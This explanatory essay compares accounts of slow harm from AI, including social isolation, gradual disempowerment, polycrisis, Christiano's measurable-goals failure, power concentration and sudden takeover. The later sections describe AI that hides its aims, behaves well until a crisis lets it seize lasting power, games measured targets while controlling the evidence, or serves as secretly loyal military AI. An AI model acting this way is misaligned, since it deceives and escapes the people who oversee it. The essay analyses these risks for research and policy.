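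Reordering social media feeds has a small but measurable effect on how people feel about their political opponents. Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of about 1,200 Americans for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. When the extension moved hostile and anti-democratic political posts further down, people's feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. According to the researchers, American attitudes usually change by that much in roughly three years. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow if a platform did this for everyone, including the people who write the posts.

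### Why a society might fail to act

Societies have the means to correct course, but people have to want to use them. Staying at home may be a sensible choice for each person alone, which is a reason for people to act together. The American students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their whole campus could have voted to do so. About two thirds of Australian parents still supported the social media age limit after three months of poor results. But adults find it much easier to vote for limits on children than on themselves, and no comparable majority is asking governments to limit adults' use of AI companions.

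Technology companies also profit when people use their products, and they have the money to fight regulation. They and their allies lobbied against a group of Californian AI bills in 2025, spending at least $2.5 million in six months, according to campaigners cited in The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, but one of the bills became law.

Courts can change what is profitable. Infobae's *Más de 20 países prohibieron las redes sociales a menores* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay 48 American states up to $17 billion over ten years and to set daily time limits for minors that only parents can remove. The average yearly payment would be about 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, so the time limits may matter more than the money.

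The most serious doubt is whether people would still see a problem. Jedlička accepts that some people may come to regard intimacy with AI as normal and prefer it to human company. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why this matters.

Let *S* be the amount of shared life in a society and *N* the amount that people consider normal, both starting at 100. Each year technology removes 2 points of shared life, and people who notice a shortfall restore a fifth of it:

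yearly change in *S* = −2 + 0.2 × (*N* − *S*)

If people's idea of what is normal (*N*) never changes, shared life (*S*) falls to 90 and stops there, because people respond to a 10-point gap with enough effort to cancel the loss. But suppose *N* moves part of the way towards *S* each year, as older people die and younger people grow up with less shared life.

| How far *N* moves towards *S* each year | Shared life after 100 years | Yearly loss by then |
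|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90 | None |
| 1% of the gap | 81 | 0.1 points |
| 5% of the gap | 54 | 0.4 points |

In the last two cases, people resist every year and prevent most of the damage, but shared life still declines. Jedlička's negative feedback therefore cannot stop a decline if people forget what they are defending. The outcome depends on how long they remember, and books, grandparents and visits to more sociable places could all help them remember.

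### Communities that set limits together

Groups that limit technology could help too, because their members can show outsiders another way to live. Each Amish church district, usually a few dozen families, decides which technologies to allow, and tends to ask whether a new device would draw people away from the community. Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against telephones in the home. They later allowed shared telephones in sheds, where members could call a doctor or a customer but were less likely to chat for an hour instead of visiting.

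This method avoids the problem Australian teenagers faced, because the whole district gives up the device together and nobody becomes unpopular by going without. Many Haredi Jews in Israel do something similar with "kosher" phones, which block most of the internet. Some Haredi schools expect parents to use them, so a family that buys an ordinary smartphone risks losing its children's places. But these rules work because people who break them can lose their friends, their school or their standing in the community, which is more pressure than most citizens of a democracy would accept from a government.

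Such groups are also likely to last. If Amish couples have six children on average and 85 per cent of those children stay, each couple leaves about five members in the next generation. More tempting entertainment and companions could lower the share who stay, and smartphones have already reached some Amish businesses, but the group would keep growing unless that share fell to about one in three.

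This weakens the claim that a loss of shared life would be permanent. The loss would be irreversible only if a technology reached every such group or something else destroyed them.

The survival of these groups does little for people in the larger society, which might decline for centuries first. It also wouldn't necessarily preserve what those people valued, such as universities and open debate about religion.

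These communities also depend on the society around them. Amish families use modern hospitals and sell furniture to tourists. They rely on other people's soldiers and police because they refuse to fight, and on a U.S. Supreme Court ruling that lets them keep their children out of high school. If the surrounding society fell apart in a war or a pandemic, they would suffer too.

They offer even less protection against a loss of human control. A district can vote to ban chatbots from its homes, but it has no say over how machines run the economy or the state. If AI systems came to own most of the land and write the laws, the Amish could keep visiting one another only as long as those systems allowed it.

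## How does this compare with other accounts of slow harm from AI?

Several accounts of slow harm from AI describe everyone losing control in the way the Amish could. Most of these accounts are about power, wealth and safety, and they would hold even if shared culture and social bonds stayed strong. They disagree about how much would depend on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

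### Why governments and companies might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because an employer wants her work. American consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose to competitors that replaced theirs, and workers would receive much less money.

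In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments while most of the economy serves machines. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so necessities become unaffordable while entertainment and virtual companionship stay cheap. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so workers might get little warning.

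Governments also depend on people, who pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. AI could reduce that dependence even if every system did what it was told. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, many more governments could be in that position. Elections might continue, but machines would draft and interpret laws that citizens could not understand without AI help.

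The comparison with oil states is useful but disputed. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Pensioners are another counterexample, since many democracies treat them generously even though they do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and their countries still depend on younger people's work. The argument depends on whether votes and laws would protect people if governments needed nobody's work, and no country has been in that situation.

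### Harms that build up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms could accumulate until an ordinary shock becomes a disaster. She imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has ruined public debate, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

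One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a failure would spread, but the survivors might still rebuild. After the pandemic disrupted nearly every economy in 2020, world output passed its 2019 level within a year.

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, develops a similar idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He argues that AI could cause a polycrisis, a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment might each be manageable, but each could also weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality leads to unrest, and repeated emergencies exhaust public services, as COVID-19 did to British hospitals. Rich people in gated communities have less reason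 to act, and citizens who believe different things cannot agree on what has gone wrong. Bales sees three routes from there to existential catastrophe: a few people could take lasting control, AI systems could end up running society with nobody in charge, or misaligned AI could seize power from a society too weak to stop it.

Bales wants to show only that this is plausible enough to study, so he concentrates on interactions that make things worse. He acknowledges that a dramatic accident might instead lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Jedlička finds that similar accounts also leave out such responses. Leaving them out is reasonable when exploring a worst case, but it means Bales's argument gives little idea of how likely that case is.

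### Good scores and bad results

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a quieter failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure quickly. Software can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot find out the same way whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants. In his account, more powerful AI would widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would correct the worst failures at first, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for them and would themselves rely on AI pursuing measurable goals, so society would move away from what people want while its statistics still looked good.

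Organisations already pursue targets at the expense of their purpose without AI. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported that some patients had to wait in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start. People noticed because anyone could see the ambulances. In the future Christiano describes, the AI systems pursuing the target would also control much of the evidence that something was wrong.

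Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes what might happen if people fail to solve alignment. In the comments, he wrote that he expected them to solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that a slow decline would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the manipulation, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose control almost completely.

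### Power in a few hands

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar (2025), considers what happens if AI obeys the wrong people. Large undertakings have always required many workers to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with millions of capable AI workers would not have to persuade anyone to help. They might stage a coup with military AI that is secretly loyal to them, become rich enough to ignore governments, or control the information citizens would need to resist.

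Hadshar thinks this power would be hard to take back. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve little. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death, and a single world power would face no foreign rivals. But competition might give many people access to similar AI, and most powerful people today would have good reason to stop one group from outdoing them.

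A sudden AI takeover would not require any of these slow changes. In the usual version, a very capable misaligned system gains resources, perhaps while hiding its aims, and seizes control before people can stop it. Christiano's essay includes a related scenario, in which AI systems that want influence behave well until a war or disaster gives them the chance to keep power for good. Strong community ties would do little to prevent either scenario.

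### The accounts side by side

| Account | What people lose | Does it need very capable or misaligned AI? | Would well-behaved AI prevent it? | Could people reverse it? | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bonds and shared culture | Company, trust and common stories | Neither | Partly | Probably, while some groups keep up shared life | Many studies, mostly finding small or moderate effects |
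| Gradual disempowerment | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Very capable, but not misaligned | Not by itself | With difficulty, once nobody needs their work | Mostly historical comparisons |
| Accumulated harms or polycrisis | The ability to withstand shocks | Neither at first | Partly, since people could still misuse it | Unclear | Some on each harm, little on how they combine |
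| Pursuit of measurable goals | The ability to steer society | Both | Yes, if it served what people really want | With difficulty, once they cannot see the failure | Many cases of organisations gaming targets |
| Concentration of power | A say in important decisions | Very capable, but not misaligned | No, if it obeyed those seizing power | With great difficulty | Past coups and dictatorships |
| Sudden takeover | Control, and perhaps their lives | Both | Yes | Probably not | Tests in which models deceive people, but no takeover |

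Of these accounts, the cultural one requires the least advanced AI, so researchers can already study parts of it. Television seems to have reduced attendance at some meetings in Java, and people who gave up ordinary chatbots for two weeks became a little less lonely. This evidence covers the early steps of the argument, from new technology to less contact, but there is little evidence about the later steps to catastrophe. Researchers can't yet run similar experiments on an automated army, but the shortage of data on power concentration is no reason to think it less likely, because the AI it requires is only now arriving.

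More data may not settle the argument about AI companions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. When they paired optimists with pessimists about existential risk, the guests' conclusions contradicted each other 82 per cent of the time, mostly because they had different forecasts or different ideas about causes. On AI's effects on human relationships, conclusions contradicted each other only 26 per cent of the time, and definitions and values mattered more. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, cited reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the same good as relief from a human one. The study covers only one podcast's guests, but Cowen and Stock disagree about online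 friends in the same way.

The weakest part of the cultural worry is the claim that the harm would be permanent, because it could happen without anyone benefiting from keeping people apart. A dictator has a reason to prevent a revolt and, with enough AI, would have the means to do so. Companies may profit from keeping people at home, but they cannot forbid residents from reopening a community hall.

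Well-behaved AI could help residents reopen it. Nobody wants to be the first to return, so honest advice to one person at a time would change nothing. But the residents' AI assistants could ask each of them privately whether she would come back if 60 per cent of the town did, and announce a date once enough had agreed. Shulman's optimism is plausible here, though an assistant that its developer had trained to maximise hours of use would be less likely to suggest such a plan.

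### How one harm could lead to another

In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. About 12 million workers went on strike, many officials refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not give him money. The coup collapsed within days because the country needed these people's work and because the strikers had unions and parties to organise them. Automation could remove that need, and isolation could weaken those organisations.

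Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI's influence on culture could make it harder for people to coordinate, and Hadshar argues that this difficulty would make it easier to seize power. Both claims are reasonable, but they rest more on argument than on studies of isolated people. Sociable people also do not always resist a seizure of power. Germany had plenty of clubs when Hitler took office in 1933, and some of them had helped the Nazis recruit. The unions called no general strike, partly because about six million Germans were unemployed.

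Losing work can also weaken social bonds. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before and were less active in clubs. Poverty was probably one reason, so people with a generous income from AI might fare better.

A later American study suggests another reason. Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard followed people who had finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those who lost a job in mid-career were later less involved in social groups, but those who lost one near retirement were not. Being out of work may do more harm when most people of the same age have jobs, so unemployment that everyone shared might do less. But people who keep their jobs can lose workplace ties too, like the woman in the opening picture, whose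 colleagues are mostly programs.

Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. A government that paid everyone an income from taxes on AI would prevent poverty, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about culture, where a state with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture could also use that power to control what they know. Limiting a child's time with a chatbot is very different from censorship, but a system that recorded every chatbot user's identity would help a government that wanted to watch its critics.

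### A separate risk or a part of the others?

The gradual disempowerment account already covers the loss of human control over culture. Isolation and fragmentation are separate harms, because both could happen in a well-run democracy where people owned the machines and every AI system followed its instructions. They also overlap with Christiano's account, since a developer who judges an AI companion by its hours of use can end up with a product that people want more while liking it less. Almost a quarter of participants in one British experiment showed this pattern.

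However, whether isolation and fragmentation could lead to existential catastrophe depends heavily on the other dangers. If people kept control of the economy and the state, and nobody seized power, isolated towns could still shrink or become dull, but their residents would have the money and the votes to change course. Secretly loyal armies, by contrast, would be almost as frightening even if every town had a strong local community. It therefore makes more sense to treat weaker bonds as a separate social harm and a risk factor for other catastrophes than as a separate existential risk of similar size.

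Adding up the risks can also count the same disaster twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-assisted coup attempt, and that an attempt would succeed 30 per cent of the time against a public with strong social ties and 40 per cent of the time against an isolated one. The isolated society's total risk of a successful coup is then 4 per cent. Preventing all attempts would remove all 4 points, and restoring social ties would remove 1. Listing coups at 4 per cent and isolation at 1 per cent, for a total of 5, would count that 1 point twice.

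### How researchers rank these problems

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, ranks problems by how large they are, how neglected they are and how easily extra work could help solve them. Its list of core problems starts with power-seeking AI, then extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Gradual disempowerment is on a separate list of "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes as more speculative for now. Neither list has an entry for social isolation or the loss of shared culture.

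In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the problem is. It gives several reasons for doubt: aligned AI might help people solve the problem, the damage might fall short of an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, and some futures in which benevolent AI runs society might even be good.

80,000 Hours is also "pretty sure" that its overall ordering is wrong in some ways. The ranking gives great weight to future generations and to the chance that AI will soon transform the world. 80,000 Hours draws mainly on advice from a fairly small group of organisations that share many of these views, including its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Someone who cared mostly about people alive today and doubted that AI would change so much would have more reason to put loneliness on the list.

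In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. It asked about several routes to an existential catastrophe, including both of Christiano's scenarios, and the researchers disagreed considerably about which were most likely.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* looks at a much shorter period. Respondents to its survey ranked economic confrontation between countries as the top risk of the next two years. The report also warns that local polarisation and an inability to tackle shared problems will endanger the rule of law and social stability.

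Few people work on the risks in any of the AI accounts. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other AI risks. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working to prevent extreme power concentration caused by AI. Loneliness gets more attention. Britain appointed a minister for it in 2018, and the World Health Organization has set up a commission on social connection. Much less work has been done on whether isolation could contribute to a catastrophe.

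Social isolation may be easier to make progress on than the other problems, because researchers can test a phone ban or a redesigned chatbot within a year or two. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they suggest human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue. For power concentration, Hadshar suggests checking AI systems for secret loyalties and protecting whistleblowers. She also warns that publicity could give ideas to people who want power. She advises most readers to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly for now.

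Two measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose could help with several of these problems: how much of popular culture is still made mainly by people, and how common and deep relationships with AI become. Researchers could start collecting both now, while most people still remember life without AI companions.
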